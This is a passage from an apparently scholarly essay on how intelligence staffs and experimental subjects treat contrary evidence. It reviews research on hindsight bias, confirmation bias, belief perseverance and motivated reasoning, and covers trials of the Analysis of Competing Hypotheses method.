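It is unclear how much of the same evidence the governments saw. *Road to War* (Harris, DeYoung and colleagues, *The Washington Post*, 2022) describes American officials briefing Biden in October 2021 on detailed Russian war plans, drawn from satellite images, intercepted communications and human sources. Washington then shared more intelligence with its allies than usual but protected its sources, and some European and Ukrainian officials complained that they received conclusions without enough supporting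 evidence. A planning document from inside the Russian command is much stronger evidence of a planned invasion than a photograph of tanks. An ally who hears only that such evidence exists has to decide how far to trust the Americans, and Iraq had given the allies a reason for caution. Part of the disagreement may therefore have come from unequal access to the evidence rather than from misreading it.

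The Ukrainians are harder to judge, because their public statements were not purely estimates of the threat. In late January 2022 President Volodymyr Zelensky told foreign journalists that talk of imminent war was causing panic. That August he told *The Washington Post* that an open warning the previous autumn would have cost Ukraine's economy $7 billion a month. A leader who fears a run on the banks may play down a threat he takes seriously. Ukrainian officials were also divided. In November 2021 the head of military intelligence, Kyrylo Budanov, told an American newspaper that Russia was preparing to attack by late January or early February.

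Ukraine's military planners misjudged the form of the attack. Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022), in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, report that the planners expected the main effort in the eastern Donbas region. As a result, Russian troops north of Kyiv outnumbered the defenders by about twelve to one. Russia had contributed to the mistake by sharing its plan with only a small circle. Many Russian units learned that they were going to war only shortly before it began, so they would not have seemed to be preparing for one to anyone watching them or listening to their communications.

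### Failures as a sample, and the effect of hindsight

Writers have chosen most of these cases because somebody failed. Failures alone are weak evidence that explaining away contrary reports causes failure, because a staff nearly always has contrary reports and has to explain most of them away. If a historian found this habit in 18 of 20 intelligence failures and also in 18 of 20 successes, it could not account for the difference. Comparisons such as Levite's between Pearl Harbor and Midway are therefore more informative than another case of failure would be.

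Ukraine helps to correct this, because some governments correctly predicted the invasion. But their success also depended on a decision in Moscow. If Putin had called off the invasion in the third week of February, critics would very likely have called the American warnings as credulous as those about Iraq in 2002, and the French would have been known for their cool judgement.

Hindsight also affects how historians and commissions read the evidence in each case. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave participants a short passage about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. Participants who were not told the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Those told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of that at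 38%, compared with 21% among participants who were not told a result.

Hearing that the British had won raised the odds participants gave a British victory about as much as a new report with a likelihood ratio of 2.6 would have. It also changed which facts in the passage they thought mattered. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and their estimates were still too high. A commission that promises to set aside what it knows may therefore be unable to do so. Its members read thousands of pages rather than a single passage, and these experiments don't show whether that makes the effect larger or smaller.

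Witnesses have the same problem. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various results of the trips were, and later asked them to recall their answers. *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975) reports that, for things the students believed had happened, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. Urquhart gave his account of the Arnhem photographs to Ryan 23 years after the battle, and Chiles spoke to James about Willoughby 27 years after the Chinese attack. The comment of 27 October 1950 on the first Chinese prisoners and the Israeli summary of 5 October 1973 don't have this problem, because they were made at the time.

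## Laboratory experiments on how people treat contrary evidence

Archives seldom show how a staff with different expectations would have judged the same report. Experimenters can make that comparison by giving identical evidence to people with opposite beliefs. Raymond Nickerson's review *Confirmation Bias* (1998) gathered several decades of such work and found examples of the bias in witch trials, medicine, law and science. The term covers at least three habits, in how people search for evidence, how they judge it, and how long they keep a belief after its support has gone. An analyst may have one without the others.

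### Searching: the 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, tested 29 psychology undergraduates one at a time. He told each student that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The student tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason said whether each set fitted. He asked students to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

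The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most students thought of a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two. A student who tried 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24 heard that both sets fitted, and would have heard the same about any other set that goes up by two, because every such set is also in increasing order.

Only six students got the rule right the first time they announced one. Another 22 began with a wrong rule, nine of whom later announced at least one more, and one student never announced a rule. The six had tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, while the 22 had tried fewer than four. About a fifth of the six students' sets broke the real rule, compared with 4% of the others'. One of the six tried 10, 6, 4, which broke the rule, then 2, 3, 5, which fitted it, and wrote that "it is only the order that counts".

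After Wason told the other students that their rule was wrong, the next set of numbers they tried still fitted that rule in just over half of the cases. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One proposed a number, its double and its triple, and later proposed that the second number was double the first and two-thirds of the third. Wason compares this to blaming a failed spell on a slip in the wording. In October 1950, the CIA's analysts similarly changed their explanation for the Chinese soldiers in Korea repeatedly without changing their conclusion.

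Thirteen students announced exactly one wrong rule, and ten of them gave the correct rule on their next attempt. Those ten could look beyond their first idea once someone had told them it was false. Wason points out that in real life nobody tells us this. A military staff may learn that its expectation was wrong only when the enemy attacks.

### When looking for agreement is efficient

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, dispute the usual reading of Wason's result. They agree that people mostly test cases they expect to fit their hypothesis, a habit they call the positive test strategy. But people who do this are not necessarily avoiding contrary evidence. If Wason's rule had been "three even numbers", a student who tested "up by two" with 1, 3, 5 would have learned that he was wrong. Such tests did not show Wason's students their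 mistake because his rule was broader than almost any they would think of.

Suppose an intelligence officer watches 100 enemy units, ten of which are preparing to attack. He believes the attackers are the ten units with bridging equipment, but only six of those are preparing to attack. If he looks closely at a unit with the equipment, he has a 4 in 10 chance of finding that his rule is wrong. If he looks at one of the other 90, his chance is only 4 in 90. Klayman and Ha show that testing cases that fit a hypothesis is generally more likely to expose an error than testing cases that don't, when the thing being predicted is fairly rare and the hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases.

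Suppose 30 units are preparing to attack, including all ten with bridging equipment. The officer will find support for his rule however often he inspects those ten.

| What is really happening | Chance of exposing the error by checking a suspected unit | Chance by checking another unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ten units are preparing, six of them suspected | 40% | 4% |
| Thirty units are preparing, including all ten suspected | 0% | 22% |

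The Conception of 1973 was too narrow, since Egypt was willing to attack without the weapons Israel was watching for. But the Israelis also watched the canal and saw the preparations there, so they had searched well enough but misread what they found.

Where to search also depends on which mistake would do more harm. In Klayman and Ha's example, a personnel director who mainly fears hiring someone incompetent should examine the applicants he thinks are good. With a dangerous infectious disease, it is more important to re-examine people who have tested negative. For officers responsible for warning, missing a threat is usually the worse mistake, so they have reason to look in unlikely places even when they will seldom find anything there.

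Klayman and Ha describe a version of Wason's task in which Ryan Tweney and his colleagues called each set of numbers "DAX" or "MED" instead of telling people whether it fit the rule. DAX meant increasing order, and MED meant everything else. People thought they had two rules to find and looked for examples of each. They succeeded far more often than in the original task, although they tried even fewer sets that they expected to fail. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* also argues that people can solve Wason's problem without trying to disprove anything. Giving an officer a second account of the enemy to investigate may therefore be more useful than telling him to doubt the first.

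### Judging: two studies of capital punishment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, examined how people judge evidence they have not chosen. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 48 with firm, consistent views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two studies invented by the researchers, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so that neither side had the better method overall.

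Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people in 2014. In both experiments, participants used a scale from −8 to 8 to rate how well each study had been done.

| Study and participants | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
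| Study that found no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

The later participants gave higher ratings overall, but in both years each side rated the study that supported its view higher than the one that didn't. This kind of bias is therefore well established, at least for political questions on which people already have strong views.

In the 1979 experiment, students who supported the death penalty first saw only a study's finding that executions had no deterrent effect, and said it had moved them 0.7 points against the death penalty. After reading about the study's method, critics' objections and the researchers' replies, they said the same study had moved them 0.7 points in favour. The details had apparently given them something to find fault with. An intelligence report that describes its source at length may likewise give a hostile reader more to criticise, although the reader also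 needs those details to judge the report fairly.

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, studied how people come to rate unwelcome arguments lower. In two experiments, people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs and searched harder for ways to refute them. This fits Kelly's case of a reader who finds real faults in contrary reports because he reads only those closely.

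Scientists also rate research reports more highly when the results agree with what they already believe. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found this both in an experiment with advanced graduate students in the sciences and in a survey of practising scientists on opposite sides of a dispute about extrasensory perception. In the experiment, the effect was larger among students with stronger beliefs. It was also larger for broad verdicts on a report's quality than for specific questions, such as whether the researchers had randomised properly. A head of intelligence who asks "Is this report any good?" may therefore get a more biased answer than one who asks how the agent could have seen the document.

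Koehler also concluded that Bayes' rule might justify some of what the scientists did. It would not justify a scientist in then counting his prior belief twice.

The effect also appears in people without years of commitment to a belief. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 participants what they thought a study would find and then gave them a report of it. Those whose belief the report confirmed rated the study's method more highly. But people with different beliefs usually differ in other ways, such as in what they have read. *The Theory-Ladenness of Data* describes an experiment that avoids this problem by creating the beliefs in the participants. One group first read evidence that dinosaurs were cold-blooded, and another read evidence that they were warm-blooded. Both groups then evaluated further data.

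### Reported change and measured change

Lord and his colleagues became famous for a second claim, that mixed evidence drives people further apart. After reading both studies in full, supporters of capital punishment reported moving 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against. If staffs behaved like this, a contrary report would make them surer of their mistake.

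But the students were describing their own change of mind, which people judge poorly. Someone who has spent half an hour finding fault with the other side's evidence may feel more convinced than before, even if their view hasn't changed. They may also misremember their original view, as Fischhoff and Beyth's students misremembered their predictions. It is more reliable to ask people the same question before and after the experiment and calculate the difference. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarisation in people's own reports of how their attitudes to capital punishment had changed, but according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured the change directly has found any.

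The 1979 experiment also lacked a control group. Every student read the same mixed evidence, so nobody can separate its effect from that of thinking about executions for an hour. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao take seriously the possibility that thinking alone could have an effect. Their *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) finds that people sometimes move from a moderate to an extreme position after seeing mixed evidence, but not often.

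Guess and Coppock dealt with both problems by randomly assigning people different mixtures of studies and asking for their views before and after. The 118 people in the table each read one study on each side and, like the students in 1979, said their views had moved further apart. But in the full experiment, which had 686 participants according to a later *Errata*, each additional study against deterrence lowered support for capital punishment among its supporters by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Opponents' views changed so little in either direction that the change could have been due to chance.

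Participants also said how certain they were that capital punishment reduced crime, which is closer to the questions a staff has to answer. Among people with moderate views, each study that found deterrence raised this belief by about a quarter of a point, and each study that found none lowered it by about as much. People with extreme views also moved in the direction of the evidence, lowering their belief by about 0.3 of a point after a study that found no deterrence.

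Guess and Coppock found no backlash on gun control or the minimum wage either, even though they ran the gun control experiment on more than 2,000 Americans within weeks of a mass shooting. They accept that an average can hide a few people who do react this way. An earlier experiment had reported that conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Ethan Porter looked for this reaction on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and could not produce it.

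Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that people who evaluate evidence without bias can still move further apart in their views, so polarisation alone would not prove bias. But the better experiments mostly show people rating contrary evidence as poor and then moving a little towards it. They seem to underweight such evidence more often than they mistake it for support. That is somewhat reassuring, because in Rabin and Schrag's model errors become entrenched less easily when people overlook contrary evidence than when they misread it as favourable. A historian should therefore compare the staff's estimates before and after a report arrived, and not infer too much from a scathing comment in its margin.

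### Keeping a belief after its evidence has gone

People can keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. They told some students that they had got 24 out of 25 right and others that they had got only 10. The experimenters later told the students that these scores had been decided in advance. Students who had received high scores still rated their own performance and ability higher than students who had received low ones.

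The students with low scores kept an unflattering belief about themselves, so vanity cannot be the whole explanation. Students who had only watched also kept their impressions of the person they had observed. When the experimenters also explained how a false impression can survive the loss of its evidence, the students' mistaken views of themselves mostly disappeared.

Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross found the same with a more general belief in *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980). Participants read about two firefighters, one good at the job and one bad. For some participants the good firefighter liked taking risks, and for others he was cautious. The experimenters then revealed that they had made both men up, but participants continued to believe in whichever connection they had read about. The results suggested that working out an explanation helped to preserve the belief. It is easy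 to think of reasons why either a bold or a careful firefighter would do well, and those reasons can still seem plausible when the firefighters are fictional.

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994) is closer to how a staff learns of events. Participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. Fewer did so when the messages also gave another cause, such as arson.

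Intelligence agencies face this problem when they discover that a source was lying. Withdrawing his reports is not enough if analysts have already built explanations on them, as American analysts built new assessments of Iraq on old ones. Someone has to review each estimate to see how much of it is still supported without his reports. It probably also helps to say what is likely to be true, not only that the source was wrong.

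### Belief and desire

Motivated reasoning is reasoning towards a conclusion that one wants to reach. Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people who do this look for reasons that might persuade an impartial observer, and abandon the conclusion if they find none. A competing explanation is that people misjudge contrary evidence only because it seems unlikely to them, whether or not they would welcome it.

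The capital punishment experiments do not separate these explanations, since their participants presumably both believed that they were right and wanted to be. Wason's students had no reason to prefer one number rule to another, so people can search one-sidedly without wanting a particular answer. Peter Ditto and David Lopez tried to isolate the effect of desire in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). They told students that a strip of paper would react to their saliva and show whether they lacked a certain enzyme, but it was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Students who thought that an unchanged strip meant bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test. Yet most of these students were healthy and had good reason to expect good news, so the experiment does not completely separate desire from expectation. Edwards and Smith found that emotional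 conviction affected both the size and the form of the bias, which suggests that feelings matter in addition to beliefs.

Wishful thinking is a poor explanation when a staff's belief is unwelcome to its own government, as the belief in Iraqi weapons was in countries that opposed the war. At Arnhem, Montgomery's staff believed the Germans were beaten, and their plan depended on it. If desire was the main problem, the best remedy would have been to have someone with no stake in the plan write the estimate. That would not have helped if the problem was belief and the outsider shared the general optimism of that September.

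### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested two remedies in *Considering the Opposite* (1984), using the capital punishment materials again. They asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to consider at each step whether they would have given the same rating if the same study had produced the opposite result. The request for objectivity had no measurable effect, but the participants who imagined the opposite result no longer favoured the study that agreed with them. A second experiment, in which people chose questions to find out about someone's personality, gave a similar result.

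*Individual Reasoning* (Spellman, 2011), a chapter written for the American intelligence community, gives a likely reason why telling people to be fair fails. People do not notice their own bias, and they think they are fairer than others. Someone told to be objective will usually conclude that he already is. Asking him to imagine that a study had found the opposite result gives him a definite task, and he may notice that he would have forgiven the same fault in a study he liked.

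Considering the opposite is harder when there are more than two possibilities. An Israeli analyst in 1973 who considered the opposite of peace might have imagined an Egyptian attempt to reconquer Sinai, and correctly decided that Egypt was too weak for it. He would have needed to think of a limited crossing of the Suez Canal instead.

### What a headquarters has that a laboratory lacks

A staff facing deception has better reasons than a student in an experiment to distrust what it reads, so some of its suspicion of contrary reports may be justified. Wason told his students the truth about every set of numbers. Lord and his colleagues did deceive their participants, but they gave both sides the same studies rather than tailoring them to anyone's beliefs. An enemy who knows what a staff expects can supply evidence to match, as Egypt did with its exercise in 1973.

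The participants also answered only for themselves. None had to tell a general that his plan was unsound or rely on a superior to pass on what they had noticed. Lieutenant Siman-Tov read the signs along the canal correctly, but his warning failed because Gedalia held it back, a problem that no experiment on individual judgement could have revealed.

Wason's students had up to 45 minutes and could always try another set of numbers, whereas an officer may have to give his estimate before the next report comes in. If he delays, the operation goes ahead as planned, so every doubtful report in effect counts in favour of the existing view.

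The stakes in the number-rule experiment were far lower than in military intelligence, where an officer who misjudges a warning may lose a division and one who raises a false alarm may lose his commander's trust. Higher stakes might make an officer read more carefully or cling to an estimate he has already signed. Experience may not protect him from error either. Spellman notes that most known reasoning errors occur in experts as well as novices. Most of the research she reviews used American participants, typically undergraduates. She thinks it probably describes American analysts fairly well but may not describe the foreigners whose decisions they try to predict.

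## Tests on working analysts and of the methods meant to help them

Professional analysts may judge contrary evidence better than students because they do it for a living, or worse because they have published estimates to defend. Researchers have compared large numbers of analysts' forecasts with what later happened. They have also given analysts test cases in which everyone sees the same evidence, and used such cases to test the methods that intelligence agencies teach to counter bias.

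### Forecasts compared with events

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) studied 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. Between March 2005 and December 2011, they put numerical probabilities on their forecasts in the internal versions of their reports. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Experts from outside the analysts' division checked the outcomes, and 1,514 forecasts were clear enough to score.

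The analysts judged the actual outcome more likely than not in 94% of these cases. The paper's figures imply that someone who gave the same answer every time would have been right in about 60% at best. The forecasts were also well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the probabilities implied. When the analysts' probabilities were off, it was mostly because they were too cautious, especially on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes think this may be because analysts have to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and officials.

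This record is evidence against a strong confirmation bias in the unit's routine work. In Rabin and Schrag's model, people who misread contrary evidence become surer than they should be, whereas the Canadians were less sure than their accuracy justified. But managers had reviewed each forecast, often after the analyst had consulted other experts, so colleagues may have corrected an analyst's initial bias. The record also does not show how analysts responded to reports that contradicted them.

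A much larger study of individuals found the opposite error. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, analyses more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, such as expecting events that did not happen. This was true of civilians and military officers, Americans and non-Americans, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). Two minutes of training significantly improved their answers.

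Friedman's officials answered as individuals, while the Canadian forecasts came from specialists and had been reviewed, so the difference may come more from the procedure than from the people. The Canadian unit may also be unusually good. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, point out that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy. Those willing to do so may well be better than the rest.

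### Rare events inside a good average

Mandel and Barnes scored each forecast by squaring the difference between its probability and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Canadian analysts averaged 0.074. If five of their 1,514 forecasts had put the chance of a war at 0% and the war had then broken out, those errors would have added only about 0.003 to the average.

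An adjustment that improves forecasts on average can even make a surprise worse. Mandel and Barnes found that they could remove nearly two-thirds of the calibration error by making the forecasts more extreme, changing every 75% to 90%, for instance. The adjustment also changed every 10% to zero. A minister reading the adjusted forecast about the two countries would have read that neither would start a war, when the analyst had thought there was a 1 in 10 chance.

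Calibration is also hard to check for rare events. If a unit gives war a 2% chance on 50 separate occasions, and the true chance is 2% each time, there is a 36% chance that no war will occur on any of them. Nobody could then tell whether 2% was a good estimate or the unit should have said zero.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, raise other doubts about the Canadian result. Of the forecasts, 59% looked less than six months ahead, and over half were nearly perfect, so the questions may have been easy. Experts rated 55% of them as "harder", but only after the outcomes were known. They imagine a question about whether China and Japan will have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by a certain date. If no clash occurs, a rater may call the question easy, even though one nervous junior officer could have caused a clash. They add that analysts who were wrong only once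 should not expect public admiration if their one error was failing to predict a world war.

The Canadian researchers replied to part of this with a larger set of forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. They converted words such as "likely" into numbers and could score 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts. These too were accurate but underconfident, and the analysts did as well on the reports' main judgements as on the rest. The good results therefore probably did not come mainly from padding the reports with easy predictions. The results still provide little evidence about surprise attacks, because any unit sees very few of them.

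### Army analysts and two equally likely attacks

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes a 1989 experiment in which Martin Tolcott, Freeman Marvin and Paul Lehner controlled the content of reports to find out how Army tactical intelligence analysts responded to contrary evidence. Working in pairs, the analysts studied a battlefield and judged which of three routes the enemy was most likely to attack along. They then received three rounds of 15 reports each. In each round, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral.

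The new evidence did not favour either of the leading routes, so the analysts had little reason to become surer of their choice. Yet their confidence was generally high and tended to rise, whichever route they had picked. They usually recognised when a report contradicted their choice, but gave it less weight than a supporting one. They often called contradictory reports neutral, and sometimes decided that the enemy had planted them.

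An analyst in the field would be right to consider deception. But each pair saw as many reports supporting its chosen route as supporting the other, and an enemy hiding his real route would have had reason to plant the reports that fit the pair's choice. Willoughby's staff had treated the Chinese prisoners' statements in much the same way in 1950.

### How analysis of competing hypotheses works

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the best-known remedy, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Analysts score each item of evidence against every hypothesis and favour the hypothesis that the least evidence contradicts. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* in Heuer's book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) sets out the method's eight steps and calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

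The analyst starts by listing all the hypotheses worth considering, and then the significant evidence. He makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and works across each row, judging how well the item fits each hypothesis. In the table below, an imaginary staff is trying to explain why a neighbouring army has gathered at the border. The scores run from −2, for an item that strongly contradicts a hypothesis, to +2, for one that strongly supports it.

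| Evidence | Exercise | Raid | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops and tanks have gathered near the border | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Field hospitals have received fresh blood | −2 | +1 | +2 |
| The enemy has not called up its reserves | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Bridging equipment has moved forward | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Total of the negative scores | −2 | −1 | −2 |

Next he removes items that do not help him choose. The troops and tanks may be the most alarming item on the list, but they would be there before an exercise, a raid or an invasion, so he removes the first row. In the terms used earlier, its likelihood ratio is 1. Heuer compares such evidence to a patient's high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that the patient is ill but not which illness he has.

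The analyst then tentatively chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. In the versions that agencies teach, he adds up only the negative scores. Here the raid has the best score, −1. Heuer wanted analysts to try to disprove hypotheses because they tend to pick a favourite and collect support for it, and a false hypothesis can easily have plenty of support.

He also checks whether the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence. Suppose he learns that the enemy can now call up its reserves within a day. The missing call-up no longer counts against an invasion, so the total for invasion rises to zero and it becomes the leading hypothesis. Finally, he reports how likely each hypothesis is and lists future events that would change his mind. Jervis had proposed much the same precaution in 1968.

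### Trials of the method

Robert Folker, an American Air Force sergeant, ran an early trial of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with intelligence analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reported that he found a significant advantage for ACH over less formal approaches. Cheikes and colleagues call the same results mixed, because ACH helped analysts with one of the two problems he set but not the other.

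Cheikes and colleagues, including Lehner, who had worked on the Army experiment, then tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias. The trial appeared again in 2008 with Lehner as first author. They recruited 24 employees of a research corporation, 12 of whom had worked in intelligence, for a median of nine and a half years. All 24 read about the April 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS *Iowa*, the cause of which has never been settled. The Navy had considered three possibilities: the crew had rammed the powder bags too hard, friction had made a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device to kill himself and others.

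The participants received 60 items of evidence in four rounds. After each round, they divided 100 points among the three causes according to how likely they thought each was. Half learned ACH and scored each item in a table as they read it. The others read the evidence without scoring it and filled in the same table at the end. The researchers measured bias as the correlation between a person's confidence in a cause and how strongly they thought the next round of evidence supported it. A correlation of 0 would mean no bias, and 1 would mean that earlier confidence completely predicted the later scores.

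| Participants | Without ACH | With ACH |
|---|---|---|
| No intelligence experience | 0.77 (5 people) | 0.19 (7 people) |
| Intelligence experience | 0.18 (7 people) | 0.30 (5 people) |

The 12 experienced participants showed the bias, but less of it than the inexperienced participants. The correlation was 0.23 for the experienced group as a whole and 0.47 for the inexperienced. ACH greatly reduced the bias among the inexperienced. Among the experienced, the correlation was slightly higher with ACH, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

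Participants scored an item in the opposite direction to the researchers in only 14 of 984 possible cases. Like the Army analysts, they mostly saw which way the evidence pointed and gave more weight to the items they agreed with. This fits the results of the better laboratory experiments on capital punishment.

The table is based on very few people, and the analysis counted each person's repeated scores as separate observations, which makes the groups look larger than they were. The correlation may also reflect more than bias. An engineer who understood static electricity might find the evidence for friction convincing in every round because he could follow it, even if he was not protecting his earlier view.

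A researcher at King's College London later tested the version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) that the Cabinet Office teaches to British intelligence staff. She based the test scenario on the evidence about Iraqi weapons before 2003. ACH made no statistically significant difference to the proportion of participants who showed confirmation bias, or to the proportion influenced by the order in which they read the evidence. She calculated that an experiment of this size had a 78% chance of detecting a large effect, but only a 45% chance of detecting a medium one. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one remains possible. The possibility that someone was lying had the most influence on how far participants believed an item of evidence.

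A trial with 50 working British analysts measured accuracy directly. Half of them, chosen at random, took their scheduled ACH course before the test and used the method in it, while the rest took the course afterwards. All 50 had to work out which of four invented tribes a man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him, such as which languages he spoke. The instructions said he had taken a truth serum, so the analysts could ignore deception. Assuming the facts were independent, the tribes' probabilities under Bayes' rule were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

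Analysts using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) gave probabilities that were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for analysts not using it and 33 for random answers. The difference between the two groups could have been due to chance, but there was no evidence that ACH helped accuracy. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. ACH users were much better at judging which facts were useful, but this did not make their answers more accurate.

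Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel examined the same analysts' written work in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019). Most of those trained in ACH used supporting evidence despite the instruction to rely only on evidence against each hypothesis. In the group without training, 80% arranged the facts in a table of their own accord. The two groups therefore worked more alike than the researchers intended, which may partly explain why their results were similar.

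Adjusting the analysts' answers with simple arithmetic helped far more than analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The researchers changed each analyst's four probabilities as little as possible to make them add up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so they would take five points off each. This reduced the average error for both groups together from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9 points, and most of that further improvement came from the first two or three people.

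The tribe problem had a correct answer but gave analysts no reason to prefer one tribe, so it shows little about how they would treat evidence against their own estimate. It also used evidence that everyone could trust. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 participants evidence from sources of varying reliability, and again found no advantage for ACH. Enide Maegherman and colleagues trained some of 191 law students to use ACH on a criminal case. Students in both groups looked mainly for evidence that might clear the suspect, and only about a third of the trained group reported using the table.

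Reviewers found six published experiments testing analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). They concluded that ACH as a whole has little or no benefit and may do harm, and they advised agencies not to require it. The US government's 2009 training manual had called it "highly effective" without citing evidence.

### Why it may fail, and what its defenders say

Even a table filled in honestly can mislead an analyst, because it does not include priors. Suppose the staff in the invented example knows from experience that 80% of such gatherings have been exercises, 15% have led to raids and 5% to invasions. Suppose also that the three useful items are independent of one another and have the probabilities shown here under each hypothesis.

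| | Exercise | Raid | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of fresh blood | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of no call-up | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of bridging equipment | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of all three items | 3.6% | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| Probability before the evidence | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Probability after the evidence | 65% | 27% | 8% |

ACH ranks the raid first, which would be right if the three hypotheses had started out equally likely. But exercises are so much more common that an exercise is still the most likely explanation. ACH also gives the exercise and the invasion the same score of −2, although the evidence as a whole is twice as likely before an invasion as before an exercise. The scores don't reflect this difference because ACH leaves the evidence in favour of an invasion out of the total.

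Scores are subjective, and the word "consistent" can hide differences in how likely a report is under each hypothesis. A report that is one and a half times as likely before an attack as at other times is consistent with both an attack and no attack, so an analyst may well remove it from the table. Several such reports together can be strong evidence, as with the warning signs from Gaza, but none would remain in the table.

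The table also treats every row as a separate piece of evidence. If three agents repeat one informant's claim, their reports fill three rows, and a hypothesis that contradicts the claim loses up to six points instead of two. The analyst can compare only the hypotheses he has thought of, so an Israeli table in 1973 would not have helped much if it had no column for a limited canal crossing.

Defenders of ACH can answer some of these criticisms. Heuer recommended the method partly because it leaves a record of how analysts reached their conclusion, a benefit the trials did not measure. A reviewer can find a mistaken score in a table more easily than in a paragraph. Heuer also thought the table helped colleagues see where they disagreed, but in most of the trials people worked alone. Some guidance tells analysts to ask how likely each item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, which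 is the right question under Bayes' rule. Supporters can add that ACH ranks hypotheses and does not claim to give exact probabilities, but in the trial with the tribes, the ACH group ranked the hypotheses no better than the other group.

Researchers have tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) mostly on small, tidy problems. It might help more when analysts have hundreds of conflicting reports, but agencies adopted it without good evidence that it helps with either kind of problem. The record it leaves of an analyst's reasoning may be useful, as long as nobody treats the totals as probabilities.

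### Whether analysts rely on supporting evidence alone

ACH is based on the assumption that analysts left to themselves count the evidence for a hypothesis and neglect the evidence against it. In 2024 researchers led from Middlesex University questioned this. They gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets problems with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, designed so that participants' choices would reveal how they had made them.

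Only 19% relied solely on supporting evidence. Another 15% relied solely on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends, and 66% weighed both. Of those who weighed both, 98% changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with a third of those who looked only at contrary evidence. In an accompanying experiment with 161 university students and staff, people relied less on supporting evidence alone when the table had hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns, the reverse of Heuer's arrangement.

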